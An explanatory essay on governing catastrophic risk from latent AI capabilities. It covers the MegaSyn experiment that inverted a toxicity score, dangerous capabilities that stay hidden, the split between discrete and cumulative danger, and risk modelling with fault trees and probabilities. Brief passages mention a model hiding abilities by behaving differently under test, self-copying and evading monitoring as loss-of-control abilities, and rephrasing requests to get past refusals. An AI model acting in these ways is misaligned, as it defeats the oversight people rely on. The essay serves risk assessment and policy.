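# Assessing and governing catastrophic risk from a single hidden capability in an advanced AI system

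## What a latent dangerous capability is

A latent dangerous capability is an ability that could enable a catastrophe and that an AI model's developers have not yet observed. The model may already have the ability, or someone may be able to add it with little effort. The idea matters mainly for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, because their developers do not choose each ability in advance and learn much of what a model can do only after building it.

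### The drug-discovery case

A small, well-documented example comes from a narrower kind of AI. In 2020 a Swiss government conference on chemical and biological security invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that looks for treatments for rare and communicable diseases. The organisers wanted to hear how somebody might misuse drug-discovery software. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a 2022 comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, describes what happened next. They wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us."

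The company owned a program called MegaSyn that proposes new molecules. Other models predict how each molecule would behave, and a score based on those predictions steers the program towards better ones. Normally the score rises with the predicted effect on a disease target and falls with predicted toxicity. For the conference, the team made predicted toxicity raise the score instead. In under six hours the program generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents and many were new. The run took a bit of programming, open data and a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Urbina told the magazine that it wasn't any different from something the team had done before.

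A program that predicts toxicity well enough to avoid it can also be used to seek it. The company had therefore owned a dangerous program all along without thinking of it as dangerous.

Turning a list of toxic candidates into a weapon would take much more work. The scores were predictions, and nobody made or tested any of the molecules. Urbina and Ekins were uneasy about having run the program at all, and chose not to narrow the list, even by computer. Someone who wanted a weapon would still have to find a candidate that behaves as predicted, get the materials, produce it and deliver it. For example, the existence of the known agents on the list was already public, but most people could do nothing with that information.

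Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, things that looked possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. She thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the software could readily help to build a weapon. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University disagreed, arguing that generating so many candidates so fast could still speed up the work. Their disagreement is narrow. The run made it much easier to generate candidates, but it is unclear whether that step was ever what held anyone back.

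### Where the idea came from

MegaSyn could do harm even though it worked only in one area of chemistry. Kaj Sotala had made this point more generally in a 2018 book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. Earlier work had concentrated on superintelligence, a system that outperforms people at practically everything. People fear superintelligence because its abilities would include those needed to overpower humanity, so a system with only those abilities would be just as worrying. Sotala called them "crucial capabilities" and argued that they could emerge anywhere on the path from narrow AI to superintelligence.

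The chapter concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. It also addresses a common objection to worrying about superintelligence, that intelligence has many dimensions and no machine need lead on all of them. If ability on one dimension is enough to cause a catastrophe, a machine can be mediocre on the rest. The level of ability needed is harder to specify because it depends on the defences in place. For example, the same skill at biological attack is more dangerous in a world that is bad at stopping epidemics.

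Sotala was writing mostly about AI systems that turn against people. In 2023 two papers applied similar thinking to the general-purpose models that companies had begun to sell, and gave equal weight to human misuse. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, argued that developers could produce models skilled in deception, cyberattack or weapons design without trying to, and so had to test for such skills deliberately. By "extreme" they meant harm on the order of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to the social and political order. They left out structural risks, such as gradual harm from society's use of AI, because tests on a model reveal less about those.

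*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) calls this difficulty the Unexpected Capabilities Problem. Dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both during development and after release. The paper gives this as a reason to regulate the models themselves, because rules for sensitive sectors such as policing or critical infrastructure would miss an ability that nobody knew about, in the hands of users nobody had predicted. It cites the drug-discovery case but excludes such narrow models from its proposal. Anyone who builds a model to maximise toxicity intends the harm or can at least foresee it, so the law can hold that person responsible. With a general-purpose model, there may be nobody who intended the harm or could have foreseen it.

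The two papers established a way of framing the problem, and much of the later testing and policy uses their vocabulary. Neither showed that a catastrophic capability existed, and Anderljung and colleagues judged that the models in use in mid-2023 did not yet appear to have one. Seven people co-wrote both papers, so the two are not independent, and several of the co-authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

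### Why training produces abilities nobody asked for

A general-purpose model learns from examples, whereas ordinary software follows instructions written by a programmer. The model is a network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are numbers called weights. In the first and largest stage of training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples. Each time its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the task is usually to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one.

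A network trained to predict text picks up translation, programming and chemistry as a by-product, even though the task doesn't specify any of them. The training text contains all three, and a network that learns the patterns of chemistry predicts chemistry papers better than one that doesn't. Developers then train the model further to make it more useful and better behaved, using human ratings or tasks whose answers a computer can check. Even after years of practice, they cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge in a new model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers.

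Developers can filter some hazardous material from the training data, but they often can't leave out a dangerous ability without losing a useful one, because the two are the same. A system that writes working code can help write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers can summarise them for somebody planning an attack.

As developers add computing power and data, a model's average error on its training task tends to fall smoothly, but particular skills can improve abruptly. Anderljung and colleagues cite modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, where larger models went from near failure to competence quite suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Sceptics attribute many of them to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer and so hides steady improvement.

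The dispute matters a good deal for forecasting but less for latency, because an ability that grows smoothly is just as easy to miss as one that jumps if nobody is measuring it. The range of tasks that a general-purpose model might be good at is so large that Anderljung and colleagues call exhaustive testing nearly impossible.

### Capability, propensity, tools and safeguards

People often ask whether a model "would" do something dangerous, but this combines several questions. For example, a model might be good at finding flaws in software.

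An AI model's *capability* is what it can do when somebody makes a serious effort to get it to perform. Its *propensity* is how likely it is to use that ability, whether because a user asks or in the course of some other task. For example, a model might be able to find a flaw in a power station's control system and write code that exploits it, but refuse nearly every request to do so. Training a model to refuse changes its propensity but may leave the capability largely intact, which is one reason users can sometimes still get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces.

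Access to tools is a separate matter. A model that only returns text needs a person to run the code, while one with access to the internet, a command line and some money can carry out more of the attack itself. *Safeguards* are measures meant to keep the capability from causing harm: trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, limits on who may use the model, and monitoring of how they use it. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model outside the developer's monitoring, other people can remove its safeguards more easily, and nobody can recall the copies.

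Shevlane and colleagues drew a practical rule from the distinction between capability and propensity. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The case for this rule is that a model's propensity offers weak assurance when a malicious user can supply the intention and when evidence of good behaviour comes from a limited set of situations. A developer can still release such a model, but needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model will behave as intended.

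In the same paper, Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities, which complicates the concern about a *single* one. A model that can design an excellent cyberattack but cannot plan beyond the next step may not get far alone. They also noted that a user, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply the missing parts. So it seems best to read "single capability" as the last one needed for a catastrophe. One new ability can be enough if everything else is already available, but whether it is has to be argued case by case.

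### Three ways a capability can stay hidden

The simplest way for a capability to stay hidden is that nobody tests for it. This happened at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, whose staff understood their software very well but had never asked it for poisons. With general-purpose models, much of the discovery happens after release. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that some abilities become known only once a million people have the model. Much of a widely used model's behavior can also remain unexplored for a long time. Years after the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, one user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" caused a harmless malfunction that nobody had documented.

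Some abilities appear only when somebody adds a better prompt, a tool, more computing time or further training. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason through a problem step by step could greatly improve its performance, without any change to the model. Shevlane and colleagues use the term "capability overhang" for cases where a model has abilities that the research community has not yet recognised.

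Tools have a similar effect. Anderljung and colleagues compare the model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend on her tools, and report that a language model with a calculator, a search engine and a few worked examples does much better than the same model without them. Further training can also require little data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. Since January 2025, according to the same report, improvements have come increasingly from training after the initial stage and from extra computation when the model is used. So a test on the day of release can understate what the model will be able to do a year later.

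The definition of a latent capability includes abilities that someone could add to a model, but only if adding them would take few resources. Without that limit it would cover nearly everything, since somebody with enough data and computing power could train almost any model to do almost anything. How few is a judgement, and it depends on who might try. A month of specialist work is a serious obstacle for a lone amateur but a trivial one for an intelligence agency.

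Finally, whoever trained the model can conceal a capability. The model itself can also conceal one if it can distinguish tests from ordinary use and performs differently in the two.

### The capabilities that developers and governments track

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine kinds of dangerous capability, including political strategy, persuasion and long-range planning. Later work has focused on a shorter list.

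The worry has affected practice most for biological and chemical weapons. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons, which is weaker than showing that they would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also stresses that it remains hard to judge how much material barriers still hold people back. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley raised much the same uncertainty about the 40,000 molecules.

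The evidence is better for cyberattack, partly because researchers can test it on real software. In one competition, an AI agent (a model set up to plan and use tools with little supervision) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws, so a high score does not show whether attackers or defenders benefit more.

Automated AI research is on the list because it could cause deaths indirectly. A model that could build or improve AI systems could give other models the ability to kill people, perhaps faster than anyone could test them.

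Autonomy, or loss of control, covers abilities that would let a system keep operating when people want it to stop, such as copying itself to other computers, earning money to pay for them, or evading monitoring. Strictly speaking, loss of control is an outcome rather than an ability, and it depends more on the system's propensity than the weapons categories do, because it can happen without a malicious user.

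The list varies somewhat. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to assess four risks, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The code includes manipulation, which Sotala counted as a crucial capability, but does not list automated AI research separately. It also expects companies to look for other systemic risks, which is sensible because Collaborations Pharmaceuticals would not have put chemical weapons on any list it drew up before the invitation arrived.

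## Deciding whether a danger is discrete or cumulative

The European code lists harmful manipulation beside chemical weapons. A chemical attack could kill thousands of people in an afternoon, but manipulation would more likely do its damage through millions of conversations, few of which would look alarming on their own. An assessor has to decide early whether a danger is discrete or cumulative, because that determines what evidence is worth collecting.

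A *discrete danger* depends on whether one identifiable capability is present, and could cause harm in a single event. *Cumulative harm* builds up from many smaller effects, none of them catastrophic alone. The two can mix. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that a slow process may contain recognisable incidents, and that accumulated effects may contribute to a later catastrophe. So it helps to classify one route to harm at a time rather than a whole subject such as "cyber" or "bio". A *threat model* is a step-by-step account of one such route, covering who or what uses a capability, against what, and how harm results.

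### Four questions

An assessor can start by asking whether the harm depends on one identifiable ability. A good test is to imagine the model without that ability but otherwise unchanged. Removing a model's ability to help make nerve agents would stop it from helping a poisoner make one, however well it writes code. Removing a single ability would not prevent mass unemployment, because that would come from thousands of employers using many of the model's skills.

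Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws a similar contrast between linear and non-linear paths to harm. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Chin treats the model's capability as the potential source of harm and describes the path from there to mass casualties as linear. Non-linear paths have feedback loops and small failures that set off larger ones. Chin also lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, although people often use one name for both.

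The assessor next considers whether the harm could arrive in one event. This depends on how fast the harm occurs, not how fast the AI's abilities appear or how long an attacker prepares. A terrorist group might spend two years on a pathogen and release it in a minute. The epidemic would take months to spread, but the best opportunity to prevent it would already have passed. The assessor therefore needs to know how much harm people could still prevent after the first visible damage.

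The third question is whether smaller harms would give warning. When the same process produces both small and large harms, as in online fraud, the small ones show how common it is and whether it is getting worse. But a new ability to disable power grids might do no harm until somebody uses it. Early warnings are good evidence that a danger is cumulative, but their absence is weaker evidence that it is discrete, because a system can also weaken for years without visibly failing.

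Finally, it can matter a great deal whether people could reverse the harm. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks debates about AI risk down into their premises. In one of these debates, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy holds that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity, but that existential risks allow no second chance. He therefore denies that a history of recoverable mistakes is any comfort about the worst cases.

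Reversibility shows how serious a mistake would be, and so whether society can safely learn by trial and error. It does not by itself show whether a danger is discrete or cumulative, because engineers can restore power after a sudden blackout, whereas a slow loss of political freedom might be permanent. According to Chin, the European code considers similar features when selecting systemic risks: how fast a risk moves, whether it cascades, and how hard it is to reverse.

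### How far incident records help

Suppose a database contains 400 cases of some harm from the past year. If such cases occur independently and at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The standard error is therefore about 20, or 5% of the count. If a new safeguard cut the number of cases by a fifth the following year, the drop would be about three times the standard error of the difference between the two counts, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

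Four hundred incidents a year is a realistic number. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The increase is more than five standard errors.

If a harm occurs at a steady rate of *r* events a year, the probability of seeing none in *T* years is *e*<sup>−*rT*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. Three years without an event are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a rate of up to about one a year. To lower that limit to one event in a thousand years, the assessor would need 3,000 years without an event.

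Medical researchers call the same calculation the rule of three. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular side effect, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns reviewers not to conclude from zero events that a treatment is harmless. They should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

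Even the limit of one a year assumes that the future will resemble the past three years. That assumption fails for a model released last month, because the three years without incident were recorded with other models that had different abilities. The new model's own record covers only one month, which rules out only rates above about 36 a year. Counting past incidents therefore cannot usefully estimate the risk of a catastrophe that a new capability might cause. The assessor has to reason from a threat model, sometimes putting numbers on each step, and test the AI model directly.

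Records of frequent harms have weaknesses too, and the 5% figure does not include them. As Stanford HAI notes, human editors review each submission to the AI Incident Database, which improves the quality of the entries, but coverage leans towards English-language media and cases that attract attention. The OECD's automated monitor, which collects news in many languages, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026. New entries also often concern old events, so the count depends on how thoroughly people search as well as on how much harm occurs. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 109 entries between February and April 2026, partly because its editor was searching Balkan news sources for cases that earlier searches had missed.

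Drug regulators have faced the same problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

Severity is even harder to judge. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the harm in ten incidents. Their agreement scored 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The figure is rough because the sample is so small, but it suggests that estimates of total harm across hundreds of incidents are likely to contain large errors. The records are more reliable for tracking broad changes in the types of incidents. For example, MIT found that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

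Incident records work for frequent, visible harms, but many cumulative harms are neither frequent nor visible, and some leave no incident to count. Li and colleagues imagine a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the replies may make it harder for the user to consider any other explanation. They do not claim that assistants generally have this effect. Testing for it would require following users over time and comparing them with similar people, because a user's isolation may have led them to the assistant rather than resulted from using it.

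### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Several later writers take their version of the distinction from philosophy. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the risk lies in abrupt, large-scale events. Her standard example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system that takes over the world's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

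A discrete danger is a decisive risk only if it is also existential. An engineered epidemic that killed a million people would be discrete but not existential, because humanity would recover from it. Kasirzadeh writes mainly about superintelligence, though she adds that her argument holds for narrower systems with extreme, uncontrollable capabilities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws the lines differently. It divides only systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones, and puts biological and cyber misuse under a separate heading.

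Kasirzadeh compares the two routes using systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a connected whole affect one another. The analyst traces a disturbance from its source, through the connections that spread it, to the points where it grows. A failing power station, for example, can overload its neighbours until they fail too. Eventually the whole system may pass a tipping point, after which even a small push changes it drastically.

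On the decisive route, a single superintelligent system is the source of disturbance and can affect almost everything. It acquires computing power, which makes it better at acquiring more, and nothing slows it down. On the accumulative route, many AI systems each disturb some part of the economy, politics or the military. These disturbances reinforce one another, and each one leaves society less able to correct the next.

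Kasirzadeh's illustration is a "perfect storm" set in 2040. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals hack into homes through smart mirrors and refrigerators, and governments watch nearly everyone. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and she cites the Collaborations Pharmaceuticals experiment to support this possibility. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that AI had already destabilized. People who no longer trust any source of information riot, governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

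She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why the survivors could not rebuild, which would have to be true for the collapse to be existential.

A second objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions and their interactions. Kasirzadeh replies that recognising the complexity helps people decide what to monitor, but she accepts that suitable monitoring systems still need a lot of development. The accumulative hypothesis is therefore mostly a reason to develop those systems, and does not yet provide measurements that an assessor can use.

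She concludes that the two routes need different governing institutions. Decisive risks need central control similar to nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response. Accumulative risks need many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole system. She would run both in a tiered arrangement.

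Kasirzadeh also wants safety researchers to give the two routes equal attention, but her case for this is weaker. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis is less plausible than the decisive one, though that is not evidence that they are equally likely. She leaves simulations that might help settle the question to future work.

### Polycrisis and gradual disempowerment

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a related argument with three claims, which a critic can attack separately. The first is that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, easier access to weapons, and greater inequality. The second is that these harms will interact, making their combined effect much worse than the sum of their separate effects. The third is that the total harm will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

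Bales's main mechanism for the second claim is that some harms weaken society's general ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest and a weaker state. Repeated attacks use up money and attention, much as COVID-19 at its peaks left British health services with little spare capacity. Rich people can buy protection from many of the effects, so the people most able to act may have less reason to do so. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong.

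Bales's model assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that AI agents do not pursue unlimited goals. It does not assume superintelligence. Under these assumptions, he sees three ways catastrophe could happen: extreme concentration of power, a gradual transfer of decisions to AI systems, and an AI takeover that would have failed against a healthier society.

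He claims only that the model is plausible enough to deserve study. He concentrates on cases where things go badly and sets aside the possibility that AI will improve cyber defence more than attack, so the model can't be used to estimate a probability. His list of harms also includes discrete dangers, such as help with biological weapons. He argues that these weapons would be worse in a society already weakened by other harms.

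Kate Vredenburgh, of the London School of Economics, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to examine the hope that a serious but survivable accident would persuade people to ban dangerous AI. Her model of a decisive risk is nuclear war, which a few people with central control over the weapons could start, and her model of an accumulative risk is a financial crisis, which no single bank causes.

Before the 2008 crisis, banks had spent decades reducing the cash they held in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so its difficulties did not lead to stricter rules. The system absorbed shocks until reserves fell too low. Vredenburgh concludes that an accident is less likely to prompt stricter rules in time for some accumulative risks, because the system may look sound until just before it fails. She recommends something like the stress tests that central banks now use to estimate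 how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Nobody has yet developed a good equivalent for the effects of AI on society.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger that has no triggering event. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and, less obviously, these systems depend on people. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Governments depend on the willing cooperation of taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

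If AI does the work instead, people lose much of this leverage without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. Companies and countries that keep humans in charge may lose to those that don't. People also can't easily use one system to repair another. For example, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income solves an economic problem, but it makes citizens dependent on the state at a time when the state no longer needs them.

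The process would end with people unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves. It could happen without a sudden jump in capabilities or an AI system that seeks power, even if each system did exactly what its owner asked.

Judged by the four questions, gradual disempowerment is an almost purely cumulative danger. There is no single ability to remove or event to prevent, yet the outcome could be irreversible. There might be warning signs, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. But economic growth could look healthy throughout, which would make the signs easy to dismiss.

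In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, considers only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He thinks this unlikely because people have often organised against technologies, reinterpreted them or changed their course.

This criticism is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss why resistance might fail, and Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. But it still matters, because neither paper shows how strong the opposition would have to be to succeed. Assessors who use these models should look for strikes, boycotts, new laws and public hostility as carefully as they look for the trends these might interrupt.

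### The case for looking for single capabilities

A developer who fully accepted the accounts of cumulative danger would still not know what to do differently before releasing a model. If the danger is discrete, the developer can name the ability, test whether the model has it, and withhold the model or restrict access if it does. Chin recommends capability evaluations for risks that arise from what a model can do, and says that traditional risk management suits linear paths to harm. Outsiders can repeat a test and dispute its result. It is also clear that the developer has to act before release.

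Diffuse harm has no such point of control. Kulveit and colleagues discuss remedies such as compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and taxes on the revenue they generate. All of these reduce the value AI could produce, so companies will have a reason to evade them. A country that adopts them alone may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues expect measures that limit AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and say that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

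Discrete dangers are also worth dealing with early. After a deliberate release of a pathogen, for example, people would have very little time to respond, and the first release could be the worst. If they notice a slow decline, they may have years to try one remedy, see it fail and try another.

All this depends on somebody having thought of the ability, which is hard when the ability is latent. Withholding a model also works only while few developers can build one like it and nobody steals or publishes the weights. Discrete dangers are easier to control, but they are not necessarily larger. Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for the tendency to underestimate harms that build up over a history of use, because vivid events and isolated outputs are easier to examine. How to divide money and attention between discrete and cumulative dangers is a separate decision.

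### Cyberattack as a test case

AI-assisted cyberattack belongs in both categories because the four questions have different answers for a growing volume of ordinary attacks and for a single attack on essential infrastructure.

| Question | Many ordinary attacks | One attack on power grids |
|---|---|---|
| Does it depend on one identifiable ability? | No. Phishing, password theft and malware all contribute. | Probably. The attacker must be able to find and exploit flaws in control systems. |
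| Could it arrive in one event? | No. Losses mount over months and years. | Yes. |
| Would smaller harms give warning? | Usually, though many victims keep quiet. | Perhaps not, if the ability is new. |
| Could people reverse it? | Mostly, at a price. | They could restore power, but not the lives lost in the meantime. |

An attack can happen as a single event without being catastrophic. Bales gives the example of WannaCry, a 2017 outbreak of malicious software that locked computers and demanded payment. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, but the health service recovered. To pose a discrete catastrophic danger, an AI system would have to be able to do far more damage, or do it in many places before anyone could respond.

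Kasirzadeh's scenario treats cyberattack as both a cumulative and a discrete danger. Attacks on homes and networks grow more sophisticated over the years and erode security. Then an attack on power grids causes simultaneous blackouts on three continents. She writes elsewhere in the paper that a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society, but these blackouts would be a disaster even for a healthy one. The scenario therefore supports the accumulative hypothesis less than it first appears to, because it relies on a discrete danger for its decisive event.

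The assessor can separate the effects of the grid attack and the years of erosion by removing each in turn. This means asking whether, without the ability to attack the grids, some other shock would have had the same result, and whether society would have recovered from the attack without the erosion. If both changes would help, the danger needs two threat models. Incident records and surveys can inform the erosion model, and a capability test can inform the attack model.

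A stress test of the kind Vredenburgh describes would connect discrete and cumulative dangers. An electricity company could work out how long it would need to restore supply after a coordinated attack, given its current staff, spare parts and backup systems. If that time increases from year to year, the same hacking ability becomes more dangerous even though the model has not changed.

### The cost of choosing wrongly

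An assessor who treats a discrete danger as cumulative will wait for data, planning to strengthen the safeguards once small harms begin. No incidents appear, so the safeguards stay as they are. If the model does have the dangerous capability, the first incident may be the catastrophe. The mistake is easy to make because collecting data before acting is normally good practice, and because three years without an incident seem like stronger evidence of safety than they are.

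The opposite mistake is to treat a cumulative danger as discrete. The assessor tests each new model, finds no ability above the *capability threshold* (a level, fixed in advance, that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt), and approves it. Each approval may be correct while the combined use of the models does growing damage. Li and colleagues warn against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use just because nobody found an unacceptable response among the sampled outputs. Withholding one model also achieves little if the harm comes from thousands of ordinary uses of many models.

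Even correctly classifying a danger as discrete leaves room for a related error, because the risk can still accumulate over repeated decisions. Vredenburgh describes this error in discussing the precautionary principle, which roughly tells decision-makers not to choose policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. Its recommendation depends on whether they consider one decision or a whole series. Suppose, for illustration, that each release of a slightly stronger model carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. Each release might look acceptable beside its benefits, but a hundred of them would carry a combined risk of nearly 10%.

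If the answers conflict and the assessor cannot separate the routes, it seems safer to treat the danger as discrete at first. This may needlessly delay a useful model. But a developer that tests before release can still study the slower effects afterward, and published weights cannot be taken back if a later test finds the ability.

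## Estimating the risk from capability to catastrophe

An assessor who has decided that a danger is discrete still needs to estimate how large it is. A test score is not enough for this, because it measures only the model, not the people who might misuse it, the defences they would meet or the damage they could do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model. The risk model's output has to be expressed as likelihood and harm, such as the yearly chance of an epidemic or the expected number of deaths.

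### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened by breaking each accident into steps they know more about. A *fault tree* starts from the disaster and works backward to the combinations of events that could cause it. An *event tree* starts from an initial event and works forward through what might follow. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both to a study of nuclear reactors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

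An assessor worried about power grids could put a long blackout at the top of a fault tree. The blackout happens only if an attacker takes control of enough equipment and the operators fail to restore supply quickly, so the assessor multiplies the two probabilities. The attacker could get in with a stolen password or through an unknown software flaw. Either route is enough, so the assessor works out the chance that both routes fail and subtracts it from one.

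Suppose, with invented numbers, that the password works 10% of the time, the flaw works 5% of the time, and operators fail to restore supply 20% of the time. An attempt then causes a long blackout with probability (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) × 0.2, or about 3%. Now suppose an AI model makes the attacker ten times better at exploiting flaws, raising that route's success rate to 50%. The probability of a long blackout rises to (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) × 0.2, or 11%. This is less than a fourfold increase because the attacker already had another way in and the operators are as good as before. The increase is the model's *uplift*, the amount by which it raises an actor's chance of success.

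Fault trees also define more exactly what it means for one capability to be the last one needed for a catastrophe. Engineers look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events sufficient to cause the disaster. A capability is the last one needed if everything else in one of these combinations is already in place.

The event tree for the same danger would start with a model that can find flaws in control systems. It would branch according to whether a hostile person gets access, whether the model refuses to help, whether the electricity company notices the intruder, and so on. Many branches would end harmlessly or in a short local outage. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends working in both directions, because each can expose gaps in the other. Working forward may reveal disasters that nobody had thought to put at the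 top of a fault tree.

They also suggest an exercise that could help with latent capabilities. The assessor takes one feature of a system at a time, such as its knowledge of biology, and imagines it at the highest level plausible for that system while keeping everything else fixed, then asks what new harms become possible. At Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, this exercise might have led researchers to consider toxicity before the conference invitation prompted them to.

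Engineers developed these trees for machines whose parts have known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can divide a neural network into such parts, and that an AI system may fail in ways that no diagram shows. This is a serious problem for estimating whether an AI system will turn against its operators. It matters less for estimating human misuse, where most of the steps involve people, laboratories, computer networks and police, and the model affects only some of them.

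### Three probabilities

A full tree can have dozens of steps. Wisakanto and colleagues propose a much shorter calculation for likelihood, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out as a product of three factors:

*P*(harm) = *P*(capability exists) × *P*(misuse, if it exists) × *P*(harm, if misused)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If it could, there is a 5% chance each year that somebody seriously tries to use it for that purpose. If somebody tries, there is a 2% chance that the attempt leads to an epidemic. The yearly probability of such an epidemic is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. If the epidemic would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 200 a year. This is an average over thousands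 of possible years, nearly all of which would have no deaths.

If a test then shows the capability is present, the first factor becomes 1, the yearly probability rises to 1 in 1,000, and the expected deaths rise to 1,000. If the test finds nothing, the first factor falls by an amount that depends on how good the test is.

The errors in the three factors multiply. If each factor could be three times too high or too low, and all three err in the same direction, the expected deaths could be as few as 7 or as many as 5,400. Independent errors would partly cancel, giving a likely range of about 30 to 1,300. That range is too wide to show that one model is twice as dangerous as another, but narrow enough to distinguish a danger of this size from one that kills a few people a century.

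The second factor can also change when the first does. While a capability is latent, potential attackers may not know about it either. Some of them could decide to attempt an attack once they learn that a model has it, so an assessor who raises the first factor to 1 but leaves the second at 5% may underestimate the risk. For loss of control, which needs no human attacker, the second factor has to include the chance that the system uses the capability on its own.

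Wisakanto and colleagues accept that assessors can't estimate probabilities precisely. In their method, assessors place likelihood and severity in coarse bands, each of which may span a factor of ten, and record their reasons for each choice. When members of a team disagree widely, they examine one another's reasoning and select the highest reasonable estimates. This is a sensible way to avoid missing a danger, but anyone who later treats those estimates as averages will overstate the expected harm.

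### Many attempts with the same model

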